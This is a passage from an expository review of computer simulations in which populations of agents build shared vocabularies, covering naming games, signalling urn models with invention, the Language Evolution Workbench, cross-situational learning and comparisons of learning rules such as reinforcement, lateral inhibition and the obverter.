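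The alternative is to let the speaker choose which meaning to talk about. Each agent remembers the last few interactions involving each meaning and each form, and uses them to estimate how well it and the rest of the population would understand one another. It introduces a new meaning only when this estimate is as high as it can be for the meanings it already knows, so it settles the words for those first. Otherwise it talks about a known meaning, favouring those that have recently raised the estimate most.

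A memory of two interactions worked best. The population agreed about four times as fast as with random topics, and the average lexicon never exceeded its final size of 40 pairs. By the time the population agreed, each agent had spoken about each meaning only about 15 times, less than half the number of agents. Longer memories also kept lexicons small but slowed agreement in proportion to their length, because an agent counts missing memories as failures. With a memory of ten, it needs ten consistent conversations about a meaning before it can be fully confident. A memory of one let lexicons grow beyond their final size, but their peak was only half as high as with random topics.

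Choosing carefully among known meanings helped less than one might expect. Agents that chose among them at random were slower than agents that chose carefully, but they still did better than the random-topic population when memories were short. Much of the benefit comes from holding back new meanings. This probably also reduces invention, since an agent that waits before raising a meaning will often hear another agent's form for it first.

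All these figures come from one population size and one vocabulary size, with eight runs for each setting. The method also assumes that speakers can pick their topics freely, but the situation often determines what people need to talk about.

### Errors as a source of new forms

Under all the rules so far, invention ends once everyone has a word. Steels and Kaplan confirmed in *Spontaneous Lexicon Change* that newcomers can gradually replace the whole population without changing the vocabulary. Real languages are less stable. English speakers moved from "shall" to "will" for the future, although "shall" worked well and "will" meant something else.

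Steels and Kaplan proposed that the new variants come from mistakes. In their simulation, each letter of a form had a fixed probability of changing on its way from speaker to hearer. They also modelled mistakes about which object the speaker had pointed to, which attach old forms to new meanings, and mistakes in memory, which shift the balance between existing competitors. Only errors in the form itself create new forms. (In games with longer utterances, a hearer can also create one by cutting an utterance in the wrong place.)

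To cope with this, hearers had to accept inexact matches. A hearer collected every form in its lexicon that resembled what it had heard. For each possible pair of form and object, it added up how close the form was to what it had heard, how likely it was that the speaker meant that object, and the weight of the pair. It then chose the pair with the highest total.

Variants persist because hearers tolerate small differences in form. When each letter had a 0.3 probability of error, a four-letter word reached the hearer unchanged only about one time in four, and no form became dominant. When Steels and Kaplan switched the errors off, no new forms appeared and "ludo" became the most common, but "mudo" remained in use. An agent that knows only "mudo" understands "ludo" well enough for the conversation to succeed, so neither agent has a reason to change its word. Tolerance does not help a hearer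 understand a word made of random syllables the first time its inventor uses it.

Established words changed only when errors and newcomers were combined; neither was enough alone. In a run of 30,000 interactions, Steels and Kaplan first let the vocabulary form, then replaced one agent every 100 interactions, and the vocabulary did not change. Next they added errors at a probability of 0.05 per letter, enough to alter about one four-letter word in five. The vocabulary held for a while. Then "pagi" overtook "bagi", the established name for one meaning, and "kagi", "kugi" and "kugo" each led in turn before "kugo" won outright and a new stable period began. Each step changed a single letter, and by the end only the "g" of "bagi" was left. Most conversations still succeeded throughout. Steels and Kaplan's explanation is that a newcomer may happen to learn a minor variant first and then spread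 it.

Noise does much more damage while a vocabulary is forming than afterwards. In *An architecture for evolving robust shared communication systems in noisy environments*, Kaplan, Steels and McIntyre raised the error rate to 0.5 per letter, so that a four-letter word would arrive intact only one time in sixteen. Twenty agents starting from nothing built a vocabulary very slowly. When they formed one without errors and the same noise was then added, success stayed very high. The contrast was sharper for errors in pointing. At a rate of 0.7 no vocabulary formed, yet one that had formed without errors survived the same rate. Hearers can use known words to interpret a bad gesture and a clear gesture to interpret a garbled word, but agents without words have only the gesture.

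### A chance of invention that never reaches zero

*Inventing new signals* (Alexander, Skyrms and Zabell, 2012) models a signalling game with one sender and one receiver. The sender can invent a new signal at any time, even when it already has one that works. Because there is no population, N/2 does not apply, and any synonyms come from the single sender.

Ventura explains the model with urns in *Signaling in an Unknown World*. For each state, the sender has an urn that starts with one black ball, and it draws a ball at random whenever that state occurs. If the ball is coloured, the sender sends the signal of that colour. If it is black, the sender invents a new signal. When the receiver acts correctly, the sender puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour, or one of a new colour if it has just invented a signal. After a failure the sender adds nothing, and a newly invented signal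 disappears. In Loetzsch's game, by contrast, an inventor stores its form at once, before anyone has understood it.

The sender never adds a second black ball. If an urn holds R coloured balls, nᵢ of them in colour i, then:

chance of inventing a new signal = 1/(1 + R)

chance of sending signal i = nᵢ/(1 + R)

If the sender forgets nothing, R is the number of times it has communicated that state successfully. The chance of invention is 1 at the start, 1/2 after one success, 1/10 after nine and 1/100 after 99, and it never reaches zero.

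If every act counts as a success, the model becomes what mathematicians call the Chinese restaurant process. The sender then invents a signal with probability 1 on the first use, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, so the expected number of signals after n uses is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. That is about 5 signals after 100 uses, 7.5 after 1,000 and 10 after 10,000. Most inventions happen early, but they never stop completely. The model also has a parameter for the strength of invention, and when it is zero, the model becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a ready-made stock of signals.

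Agents that already have signals can benefit from inventing more, because the existing ones may not be good enough. In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) considers a case with three equally likely states and three acts but only two signals, where sender and receiver can succeed at most two times out of three. A third signal removes this limit. Even with enough signals, learners can get stuck using one signal for two states, which is homonymy. Alexander and colleagues found that invention helps them avoid this. A speaker in the naming game can't escape homonymy this way, because it never invents a form for a meaning that already has one.

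The drawback is that old synonyms pile up unless the sender also forgets, because success with one signal doesn't weaken the others. Ventura reports that Alexander and colleagues compared two ways of forgetting, both of which begin by picking one of the sender's urns at random. In the first, the sender throws away a ball drawn at random from that urn, and rarely used signals kept accumulating. In the second, the sender picks a colour at random and throws away one ball of that colour, and communication became more efficient. If an urn holds 90 red balls and 10 blue ones, the first method removes a blue ball one time in ten, and the second does so half the time. The second method therefore weakens minor signals, much as lateral inhibition does, although the sender never compares them.

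Too much forgetting can also harm communication. Ventura added a world in which sender and receiver keep discovering new states, and ran each setting 100 times for 50,000 rounds. When the sender lost one ball at a time, communication stayed far better than chance even if the sender forgot something in nine rounds out of ten. When the sender lost a whole signal at a time, forgetting with a probability of 0.00001 per round did no harm. At 0.1, the two agents did no better than chance because they lost signals faster than they could replace them.

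## Simulations in which the hearer must guess the meaning

In the naming game, a word means only the object the speaker points to, so the hearer always learns exactly what the word means. Critics object that this assumes most of what the simulation is supposed to explain. The linguist Andrew Smith (2005), in *Stable communication through dynamic language*, calls the problem the "signal redundancy paradox". If meanings pass directly from one agent to another, signals tell the agents nothing new, so they have no reason to put time and energy into learning them. Blythe and Fisch (2025), in *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication*, apply the same reasoning to feedback in general. An agent can tell its partner whether it understood correctly only if the two already have some way of communicating what they meant.

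The objection is weaker if agents need pointing only while they are agreeing on a word and can later use the word without it. Pointing also leaves the meaning uncertain when there is more than one thing to say about an object. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist with a companion whose language he doesn't know. They see a rabbit, and the companion points to it and says "gavagai". The linguist will probably guess "rabbit", but the word could also mean "dinner" or "let's go hunting".

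### Objects with several properties

Loetzsch adds a small version of Quine's problem to the naming game by giving objects properties instead of permanent identities. Each scene contains two to five objects, and each object has ten of the world's 15 properties. To refer to an object, the speaker must find a property that no other object in the scene has and say its word for that property.

Suppose the scene contains a green, big, sour object, a red, big, sour one and a red, small, sweet one. The speaker says "fabesi" and points to the last of these. A hearer that has never heard the word can rule out "red", because another object is red, but "small" and "sweet" fit equally well. It stores both, each with a weight of 0.5. If it later hears "fabesi" when the speaker points to a small, sour object beside a big, sweet one, the weight for "small" rises to 0.6 and the weight for "sweet" falls to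 0.3.

Loetzsch's "faruve" example shows how the scene and the weights work together. Three objects, here called A, B and C, are in view, and the speaker wants to refer to B. Properties 1, 7 and 9 each set B apart. The speaker has no word for property 1, and its word for property 9 has a weight of 0.6. It has two words for property 7, and the stronger one, "faruve", has a weight of 0.7, so it says "faruve". The hearer has linked this word to three different properties:

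| Property | Hearer's weight for "faruve" | Objects with this property | Weight after the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | A and B | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | C | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.5 | B | 0.6 |

The hearer gives most weight to property 4, but two objects have it, so the speaker cannot be using it to single one out. The hearer tries property 5 next and wrongly points to C. When the speaker points to B, the hearer finds that property 7 would have led it there. It therefore updates its weights as if it had chosen property 7 and succeeded, raising that weight and lowering the two competing ones. The speaker doesn't know this and lowers its own weight for "faruve" after the failure.

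Unlike in the naming game, the weights here let agents keep several guesses about a word's meaning and use later scenes to choose between them. Ten agents reached complete success after about 5,000 interactions, compared with 1,500 in the naming game, and eventually had exactly one word for each of the 15 properties. Loetzsch leaves out the 45% of scenes in which no single property could identify the topic. Agents tried ten other meanings for the word "dubifo" before they all used it for property 2.

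Pointing can also reinforce a misunderstanding. In one conversation the speaker said "ziraxo" and meant property 6, while the hearer took it to mean property 5. The same object had both properties, so the hearer pointed to the right object and both agents raised the wrong combination of weights. How much this matters depends on how speakers choose among the properties that would identify an object. If they choose the one for which they have the strongest word, success passes 95% even with 100 properties. This figure overstates how much the agents agree, because speakers avoid the properties they have not yet agreed on, and their lexicons still contain many competing links between words and properties.

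If speakers choose at random, the population still reaches complete success with up to 50 properties. With 75 or more, success levels off at about 25% and agents' lexicons change in almost every interaction. In a world that large, a topic has many distinguishing properties (almost eight on average with 100 properties), so a hearer's first guess is usually wrong, and in a fifth of the successful conversations the two agents mean different things. Agents can then no longer use success to determine which pairs to strengthen. The naming game, by contrast, only takes longer when it has more objects.

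Loetzsch also let speakers combine words, which allowed them to describe every object. When a conversation failed, however, agents couldn't tell which word was responsible. In one conversation, speaker and hearer agreed on the meaning of "lawabe" but not "dolage", yet both lowered their weights for both words. Ten agents still reached complete success after about 4,000 interactions, because each word turned up in many different combinations. When every combination of properties had its own word instead, only about half of the conversations succeeded after several thousand interactions.

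### The Language Evolution Workbench

In Loetzsch's simulations, the speaker still shows the hearer which object it meant, and both agents perceive the same list of properties. Carl Vogel's group at Trinity College Dublin removed both of these advantages for the hearer in the Language Evolution Workbench, a simulation program with more than 20 adjustable settings. Vogel and Woods described the early version, in which researchers could vary settings such as the number of agents and the capacity of their short-term memory, in *A platform for simulating language evolution* (2006). Bachwerk and Vogel added groups and a new forgetting mechanism in *Modelling Social Structures and Hierarchies in Language Evolution* (2011).

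An agent in the Workbench keeps a record of the events it experiences and, like Loetzsch's agents, has a lexicon of triples of meaning, form and weight. The meaning is an event or part of one, and the form is an utterance or part of one. The weight goes up every time the agent experiences the meaning and form together, and gradually goes down through forgetting. It therefore measures how familiar the pair is, whereas a weight in the naming game measures how well a pair has worked. Successful communication doesn't raise the weight, and no rule lowers the weights of competing pairs.

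In each interaction, the program presents an event to two agents, and the speaker comments on it. An event might consist of the four elements "xcvww", "human", "twedf" and "inanimate". Agents do not take in an event as a ready-made list of meanings. Each one divides it into pieces in its own way:

| Agent | How it divides the event |
|---|---|
| Speaker | xcvww / human / twedf inanimate |
| Hearer | xcvww human twedf / inanimate |

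The speaker looks up a word for each of its three pieces and invents one where it has none. The hearer knows the utterance is about this event, but not which piece each word stands for. If a word is in its lexicon, the hearer uses the meaning stored there. Otherwise it assumes the word stands for one of its own pieces. In this example the two agents have no piece in common, so any new word-meaning pair the hearer stores will differ from the speaker's. Nobody points to the meaning or tells the hearer whether its guess is correct, and the hearer strengthens whatever it guessed, right or wrong.

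Word boundaries are another source of error. A newly invented word is always a single phoneme, which in the Workbench means a consonant and vowel together, such as "ba". Hearers perceive the sounds perfectly but don't know where one word ends and the next begins. If a speaker says "ba", "ti" and "gu" in a row, a hearer may divide them into "bati" and "gu". The hearer then stores "bati" as a word and may use it when speaking, so the population acquires longer words that no speaker invented.

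The agents attend to the same event and know that the speaker is commenting on it, but they get no other help. Bachwerk and Vogel prefer to give the agents as few abilities as possible, because each one is an assumption about early humans that needs evidence.

### Isolated groups and a central agent

Bachwerk and Vogel used the Workbench to ask which kinds of community help a shared vocabulary emerge. They divided nine agents into three groups of three and had speakers choose a hearer from their own group 0%, 33%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on the setting. At 33% the nine agents mixed freely, and at 100% the groups never talked to one another. In half of the settings they added a central agent, modelled on a dominant male, to whom the other agents addressed 20% of their utterances. It was no more likely to speak than any other agent. They ran each of the ten settings 600 times,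 with 200 rounds of ten interactions per run.

The more agents kept to their own group, the better they understood one another, partly because three agents have fewer private vocabularies to reconcile than nine. Loetzsch similarly notes that nearly all lexicon simulations work when the population has only two agents. Isolated agents also never have to understand outsiders, so the success rate doesn't reflect the disadvantage of having three separate dialects.

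The central agent made understanding worse. It heard words from all three groups and built up an unusually large lexicon, but it spoke too rarely to spread any of them. The other agents addressed a fifth of their utterances to it, which left them less practice with their own neighbours. Some theories hold that language arose from competition between groups, and others that it arose from cooperation within them, often under a leader. Bachwerk and Vogel conclude that their results support neither, though they concede that the social structures they simulated are rudimentary. A central agent that spoke more often might well have had a different effect.

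Understanding was low throughout. In a footnote, Bachwerk and Vogel ask readers not to be discouraged, because their goal was to show that agents at this early stage can achieve "at least some sort of recognition" of the topic. The groups being compared therefore all had poor communication systems. Statistical tests on 600 runs per setting can show that one system is reliably better than another, but not that any of them would be useful to its speakers.

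### Synonyms, homonyms and agents that talk to themselves

The Workbench produces many homonyms. An agent inventing a word does not check whether it already uses that word for something else, so it can give an old word a new meaning. Homonyms also arise from an oddity of the program, which lets an agent pick itself as the hearer. Bachwerk and Vogel liken this to thinking. An agent that invents a word for one piece of an event and then hears its own utterance doesn't remember what it just meant. It may divide the event differently or choose another piece, and so end up with two meanings for the new word after a single conversation.

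Agents talk to themselves more often as groups become more isolated. An agent that mixes freely with eight others picks itself as hearer one time in nine, while an agent that speaks only within its group of three does so one time in three. This is why individual lexicons contained more homonyms in the more isolated groups. The central agent never talked to itself, and its homonymy did not rise. Self-talk may also explain some of the isolated groups' advantage in understanding, since an agent talking to itself shares a lexicon with its hearer.

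Synonymy within an agent's lexicon fell only when the groups were completely isolated, so that agents no longer heard other groups' words. Synonymy across the whole population hardly changed, because the groups' vocabularies drifted apart as each lost synonyms.

### Remembering only what worked

In another study, Bachwerk and Vogel (2012), in *Establishing linguistic conventions in task-oriented primeval dialogue*, let success matter. They based it on experiments in which the psychologist Simon Garrod and colleagues had people solve a task through dialogue. Ten agents talked in pairs, and the researchers varied three things:

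- The probability that success matters in an interaction was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. At 0 agents remember everything, and at 1 they remember only conversations in which the hearer extracted enough of the meaning.
- The threshold for "enough" was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.
- Agents either kept the same partner for the whole run or changed partners every 100 rounds, with ten interactions to a round.

The threshold has no effect when success never matters, so there are 17 combinations for each partner arrangement and 34 in all, each with 600 runs.

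Understanding improved as success mattered more often, but this measure is biased, since it leaves out conversations that fell below the threshold whenever success mattered. Bachwerk and Vogel therefore also looked at what happened when a hearer relied on its lexicon. With more filtering, the meanings it found there were more often correct, because agents had not stored so many wrong guesses. Lexicons shrank, though, and hearers found fewer of the words they heard. A larger share of the remaining pairs was common to several agents. Bachwerk and Vogel describe this share with the formula

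share of pairs known to exactly n agents = a^p × b^(−n)

where p is the probability that success matters and a and b are constants. Each additional agent divides the share by b, so pairs known to the whole population remain rare even when filtering is strict.

Agents that changed partners built larger lexicons and spread word-meaning pairs more widely, but they understood each other slightly less well than agents in fixed pairs. Bachwerk and Vogel had expected the opposite, since Garrod's work suggested that a community can coordinate on more general conventions than an isolated couple. They attribute the result to how the Workbench handles conversation. Speaking and listening are separate activities, so a pair cannot negotiate over which word to use, and an agent doesn't change its choice of words in response to success. Each new partner brings more variants, and the agents have no way to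 choose among them. In the naming game, the alignment rules let agents make that choice. Bachwerk and Vogel's *Language and Friendships* instead lets success affect whom agents talk to, and ties of varying strength then develop along with the vocabulary.

Bachwerk and Vogel also infer that language is unlikely to have arisen for activities where success doesn't matter, such as gossip, and probably arose when people had to cooperate. This goes well beyond the simulation, which has no gossip or tasks, only a rule about what agents remember. The rule also reintroduces feedback, because agents have no access to each other's meanings and something outside them must determine whether the hearer understood enough. Bachwerk and Vogel have in mind outcomes such as escaping a predator or catching prey. Blythe and Fisch reply to this kind of account that being eaten signals failure at least as forcefully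 as pointing does, which leaves the paradox unresolved.

### Are perfect vocabularies the wrong result?

Bachwerk and Vogel also argue against explicit feedback because of how such simulations end. Agents in a naming game arrive at a vocabulary with no synonyms or homonyms, which then stops changing. They write that this may be efficient but "certainly does not resemble a human language", since human languages tolerate homonyms and keep changing.

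Part of this argument depends on the simplicity of the standard game. Steels and Kaplan obtained lasting change by adding errors and newcomers to a game with feedback, so feedback alone does not cause stagnation. The Workbench has the opposite problem. Its synonymy is high both within agents and across the population, as in other models without feedback, such as Vogt and Coumans's, whereas human languages tend to avoid exact synonyms. Bachwerk and Vogel admit this and conclude that all existing models lack some mechanism that would explain this avoidance.

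In *Establishing Communication Systems without Explicit Meaning Transmission*, Smith shows where such synonyms can come from. The agents begin without words or meanings. Each object has several features with values between 0 and 1, and an agent perceives each feature through a separate channel. When an agent cannot tell an object from the others in view, it splits the range of one channel in half to distinguish low values from high ones. After later failures, it splits the halves again. Because the splits are random and depend on each agent's own experience, two agents come to divide the same world into different categories.

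To talk about an object, the speaker chooses a category that distinguishes it from the other objects in view and utters a word for that category. The hearer sees the same objects but never learns which one the speaker meant. For every category that distinguishes any of these objects from the rest, the hearer adds one to its count of how often that category has occurred with the word. Its confidence in a meaning is that meaning's share of the word's total count. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. A wrong meaning fits only some of the scenes in which the word occurs, so over many scenes the right one should get the highest count.

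Speakers use the same counts, but in a way that differs from choosing the strongest form. Smith gives an example in which an agent wants to express a category called 2-0 and has two candidate words:

| Word | Times with 2-0 | Times in total | Confidence in 2-0 | What the agent would understand on hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oij | 6 | 15 | 0.40 | 1-0 (9 times out of 15) |
| gttr | 4 | 12 | 0.33 | 2-0 |

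The agent has linked "oij" to this category more often and with greater confidence than "gttr", but it says "gttr" because it would misunderstand "oij" if it were the hearer. Speakers cannot see their partner's lexicon, so they use their own instead. As a result, an agent uses each word for only one meaning at any given time.

Two agents with 100 objects, five channels and five objects in view communicated successfully in about 90% of conversations, without any feedback. Success levelled off at that rate, and at a lower one when the agents had 100 channels. The success rate closely followed the proportion of named categories that the two agents shared. It was far higher than in the Workbench, but Smith's two agents did not have to deal with a larger population, multi-word utterances or uncertain word boundaries.

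The agents also accumulated synonyms. After 1,000 conversations, one agent had five words that it would interpret as the same category and the other had six. Smith traces this to differences in their categories. If agent A invents "ujszo" for a very specific category that B has never formed, B can only link the word to categories of its own, and over time it will favour a broad one that A also has. B cannot learn A's original meaning, but A can learn B's by hearing B use the word, so eventually both use "ujszo" for the broad category, which may already have several names. A then has no word for the specific category, so it invents another, and the process repeats.

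A learning bias could interrupt this cycle. Psychologists have found that young children tend to take a new word as the name of a whole object instead of a part, and to assume that it doesn't mean the same as a word they already know. Linguists call the second assumption the principle of contrast. A closely related bias, mutual exclusivity, leads a child to look for a meaning that has no name yet. In Smith's example, an agent with such a bias would not attach "ujszo" to a broad category that already had a word.

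Smith added biases of this kind in *The inferential transmission of language* (2005). With mutual exclusivity, even agents with very dissimilar categories communicated successfully. Bachwerk and Vogel acknowledge that these constraints make communication more successful while keeping the resulting languages comparable to human ones, so the model offers an answer to their complaint about missing mechanisms. But they object that nobody has shown that people or other primates have such constraints, at least in the strong form that Smith uses. They cite work showing that bilingual children readily learn two names for one thing. Roberts (2014) adapted the minimal naming game to bilingual speakers and found that agents could communicate successfully without mutual exclusivity. Loetzsch, following the psychologist Michael Tomasello, suspects that what looks like a bias about words may be a by-product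 of children's general skill at working out what other people intend.

Smith's work also addresses the complaint that simulated vocabularies stop changing. In *Stable communication through dynamic language*, an adult talks to a child for 20,000 conversations. The adult then leaves, the child becomes the adult, and a new child arrives. The child has to infer every meaning from scenes and often ends up with a slightly different one, typically broader than the adult's. The vocabulary changed quickly over ten generations, yet the adult and child in each generation could still communicate. Uncertainty about meaning was enough to produce this change, without the signal errors that Steels and Kaplan had added.

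Loetzsch objects that learning across scenes takes many more encounters with a word than children need, that most versions give all agents the same fixed set of meanings, and that the method is hard to extend to longer utterances. Smith's agents make their own meanings, so the second objection does not apply to them, but the other two do.

### Agreement without feedback in larger populations

Blythe and Fisch ask whether a population can create a shared vocabulary when no agent ever learns whether it understood correctly. In their model, a hearer guesses a word's meaning by combining its expectation of what the speaker will talk about with its memories of the words it has associated with each meaning. It assumes that the guess is right and stores a new memory. All older memories then fade by a fraction λ. Each word also keeps a small permanent strength, α, for every meaning, so no word ever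 becomes impossible. Speakers choose words in proportion to the strength of their memories.

When the hearer knows the topic in advance, each meaning independently ends up with a dominant word. Several meanings may then share one word while other words go unused, because ambiguity doesn't hinder the hearer. Forgetting probably makes this agreement possible. Kaplan's proportional speakers, who never forgot, kept using a mixture of words.

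When the topic is uncertain, communication emerges from nothing in a large, well-connected population if

λα < C(1 − V)(A − (1 − V)/(1 + V))

C measures how much the likely topics vary from one occasion to another, A how closely the speaker's and hearer's expectations match, and V how much agents differ in their use of words. C and A are at most 1, and V lies between 0 and 1. The values λ = 0.01, α = 0.05 and C = 0.05 describe a very uncertain topic. With these values and perfectly matched expectations (A = 1), V has to exceed only about 0.005. If A falls to 0.9, V has to exceed about 0.06. If agents do not differ (V = 0), the right-hand side cannot be positive, and nothing develops.

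Differences matter because every agent moves towards the population's average use of a word, and the agents that use the leading word least move the most. The average therefore shifts towards the leading word, and a small accidental preference grows. The condition does not include the number of meanings, but with feedback the model requires fewer than 1/(λα) meanings, which is 2,000 for the same values. If there are more, nearly all early guesses fail, and agents forget the few that succeed before they can build on them.

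This result concerns the creation of a vocabulary from nothing, and Blythe and Fisch do not suggest that feedback is useless in conversation or for children learning an existing language. It also depends on hearers having a fairly good idea of what speakers have in mind before the speakers say anything, an ability the model includes as a number without explaining it. Blythe and Fisch attribute this ability to shared intentionality, the human capacity to attend to things together, and suggest that species with little of it could not build a large learned vocabulary in this way.

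## Simulations that compare learning rules and kinds of feedback

Most of the simulations so far differ in several ways at once, so when two populations behave differently, it is hard to tell which difference was responsible. For example, Loetzsch's speakers point, whereas Blythe and Fisch's hearers guess, forget and never learn whether they were right. In 1989, Hurford ran the first side-by-side test of rival learning rules, comparing two-way learners with imitators. Researchers in several fields have since proposed their own rules, and each field has tended to treat its rule as the key to a shared lexicon.

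### Four explanations of agreement

Game theorists start from reinforcement after success. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett use the urn model without invention, so the set of forms is fixed. Both speaker and hearer add a ball after a success. This rule requires very little of the agents. Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, quotes Skyrms's remark that such learners "do not have to know that they are in a game".

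Alan Beggs proved in 2005 that two agents following this rule always reach a perfect code if there are two equally likely states, two forms and two acts. With more states they can get stuck. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* (Spike, Stadler and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three. The speaker uses form A for both the first and second states, and the hearer always answers A with the act that suits the first. Only the third state has a form to itself. If the states are equally common, the agents succeed two times in three, and neither can do better by changing alone. Shearer explains that the speaker consults only the urn for the current state, which doesn't show that A is already in use for another state. Barrett proposed two remedies: punishment, which removes a ball after a failure, and forgetting.

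Steels starts with correction, in which pointing shows the hearer what a form meant even after a wrong guess, and adds lateral inhibition.

Kenny Smith (not the Andrew Smith of the previous section) starts from the biases of the learner. In the model that Kenny Smith (2002) describes in *The cultural evolution of communication in a population of neural networks*, a learner observes pairs of meaning and form, and nobody tests whether it has understood. Each agent is a small network with one connection for every possible pair. A learning rule consists of four numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, which set the change to four groups of connections:

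- the connection for the observed pair,
- the connections from its meaning to other forms,
- the connections from its form to other meanings,
- all the rest.

That makes 3⁴ = 81 rules. Smith first trained isolated agents on ten unambiguous pairs, and they could learn them under 31 of the rules. It is much harder for a population to build such a code from nothing while newcomers learn from the residents and replace them one by one. According to Spike and colleagues, every rule that achieved this had a built-in bias against homonymy. Smith concludes that people may be born with an ability to read others' intentions and a leaning towards one form per meaning, and that cultural transmission can then produce a shared code.

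Michael Oliphant argued that learned symbols are unique to humans because only humans can observe accurately what others mean. Smith replied in *The Importance of Rapid Cultural Convergence* that the learning biases needed for such symbols may themselves be uncommon.

In *Learning and the Emergence of Coordinated Communication* (1997), Oliphant and John Batali describe a procedure they call the obverter. A speaker picks the form that the population is most likely to interpret correctly, and a hearer picks the meaning that the population most often expresses with the form. They proved that if every newcomer knew exactly how the others speak and understand, communication would keep improving until it was highly coordinated. In simulations, a limited sample of observations was enough. Andrew Smith's agents chose their words using a version of the obverter.

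### One memory for all the rules

Spike, Stadler and colleagues (2013), in *Learning, Feedback and Information in Self-Organizing Communication Systems*, rebuilt all four accounts as variants of a single program, and extended the comparison in 2016. An agent's lexicon is a heap of separate memories, each linking one meaning to one form. A pair therefore has a count where Loetzsch's pairs have a weight. If n(m, f) is the number of memories that link meaning m to form f, then:

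chance of saying f for m = n(m, f) / (all memories of m)

chance of understanding f as m = n(m, f) / (all memories of f)

In this made-up lexicon, an agent has 24 memories:

| Meaning | ba | ti | gu | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| box | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| cup | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 4 | 8 | 24 |

To talk about the ball, the agent says "ba" with probability 6/10, "ti" with probability 3/10 and "gu" with probability 1/10. When it hears "ba", it interprets it as the ball with probability 6/12, because it has met "ba" equally often for the box. It interprets "ti" as the ball with probability 3/4, and "gu" as the ball with probability 1/8.

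An obverter speaks according to those chances of being understood, scaled so that they add up to 1:

obverter's chance of saying f for m = (chance of understanding f as m) / (sum of the same chance over all forms)

For the ball, the three chances are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.125, which add up to 1.375, so the obverter says "ti" 55% of the time, "ba" 36% and "gu" 9%. If the agent talked about the ball to an exact copy of itself, the ordinary speaker would succeed in 54% of conversations and the obverter in 60%. The gap widens if agents always pick the top candidate. An ordinary speaker would then always say "ba" and succeed half the time, while an obverter would always say "ti" and succeed 75% of the time.

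The population's communicative accuracy is the average of this chance over all meanings and all pairs of agents. A code is perfect when the accuracy is 1.

Lateral inhibition deletes memories that compete with the one an agent has just stored. Suppose the agent hears "ba" for the ball, so that its count of memories for that pairing rises from 6 to 7. If it inhibits homonyms, it deletes one of its memories of "ba" for the box. If it inhibits synonyms, it deletes a memory of "ti" or "gu" for the ball. In the 2013 simulations, deleting one competing memory at a time worked as quickly as deleting many.

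### What each rule needs

The standard population had 10 agents, 5 meanings and 5 forms, and agents could not invent more forms. Spike and colleagues ran each setting 10,000 times and counted a rule as reliable only if every run ended in a perfect code.

| Rule | On its own, with the same ten agents throughout | What makes it reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement after success | no run succeeded | a limited memory, punishment by the hearer, or replacement of agents |
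| Pointing by the hearer, with a yes or no from the speaker | unreliable | punishment of failures |
| Correction by pointing | unreliable | inhibition of homonyms, and of synonyms too if speakers also learn |
| Observation of meaning and form | no run succeeded | inhibition of homonyms |
| Obverter | unreliable | a limited memory or replacement of agents |

Agents with limited memory kept at most 35 memories and deleted a random old one whenever a new one exceeded the limit. Reinforcement learners reached a perfect code sooner with smaller memories, until the limit fell well below 25, the number of possible pairs. With replacement, a newcomer learned from 35 interactions, took the place of the oldest agent and never learned again. It was a new finding that replacement alone lets reinforcement learners succeed.

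Punishment gave less consistent results. Reinforcement learners reached a perfect code in every run if only the hearer learned from the outcome, and in almost every run if the speaker did too. Combined with correction by pointing, punishment hardly ever produced a perfect code. Spike and colleagues attribute this to the fact that agents can punish a wrong pair of word and meaning only when they use it. As the pair becomes rare, they seldom use it and so seldom punish it, and a few wrong memories survive indefinitely.

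Some of the rival accounts turned out to be nearly the same. In the 2013 paper, observation with inhibition of homonyms took as long to reach a perfect code as correction by pointing in which only the hearer learns, and their curves coincide. In both cases the hearer always learns what the speaker meant, and it makes no difference whether this happens before or after it hears the word. Obverters with limited memories were about as fast. Reinforcement with punishment was much slower, because hearers learn the speaker's meaning for certain only when they guess it correctly.

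### Why suppressing homonyms is enough

When agents observe meanings directly, inhibiting homonyms also removes synonyms, but inhibiting synonyms leaves homonyms in place. The difference depends on which memories affect one another.

If agents inhibit only synonyms, a memory of the ball can displace only other memories of the ball, so each meaning settles on a single form independently. With five meanings and five forms, the chance that every meaning settles on a different form is 5!/5⁵, or about 4%. On average the population would use only 3.4 of its five forms, and about 67% of conversations would succeed.

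Inhibiting homonyms makes meanings compete for forms, which can also remove synonyms. Suppose a population says "ba" and "ti" equally often for a ball, but only "ba" for a box. If agents talk about the two equally often, they hear "ba" for the box twice as often as for the ball. Each time they hear it for the box, they delete a memory of it for the ball. Eventually they use "ba" only for the box and call the ball "ti".

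Inhibiting homonyms removes synonyms only when forms are scarce. In Loetzsch's naming game, no form ever acquires a second meaning, so there are no homonyms to inhibit and the synonyms would stay. Agents in that game have to inhibit synonyms directly.

### Three requirements, and some exceptions

From these results Spike and colleagues derive three requirements for a population to reach a perfect code reliably:

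1. Speakers must pass on, at least some of the time, which meaning they attach to a form.
2. Something must work against ambiguous forms.
3. Agents must lose information.

The bias against ambiguity can be hidden in how agents learn or speak. Under reinforcement, an ambiguous form fails more often and so adds fewer new memories, and an obverter avoids ambiguous forms when it speaks. The third requirement, forgetting, matters because a population starts in disorder, and agents that never forget keep their memories of it. One more memory is 4% of the experience of an agent with 25 memories but only 0.1% for an agent with 1,000, so habits become hard to change before the population has agreed. With a limit of 35 memories, a new one always counts for about 3%. Spike (2016), in *Minimal requirements for the cultural evolution of language*, restates the requirements in terms of information theory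 and uses them to work out, without simulation, whether a game will reach a perfect code.

Loetzsch's weighted lexicon has all three features. Pointing conveys the meaning, and the ban on repeated forms keeps forms from becoming ambiguous. Lateral inhibition discards information quickly. Weights cannot exceed 1, and each success by a rival lowers a name's weight by 0.2, so five in a row erase even the strongest name.

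Yet agents can sometimes communicate successfully without losing information. Loetzsch's agents came to understand one another without alignment, despite their bloated lexicons, and a code with synonyms still counts as perfect if no form is ambiguous. When agents can invent any number of forms, they need to lose information only to keep the lexicon small.

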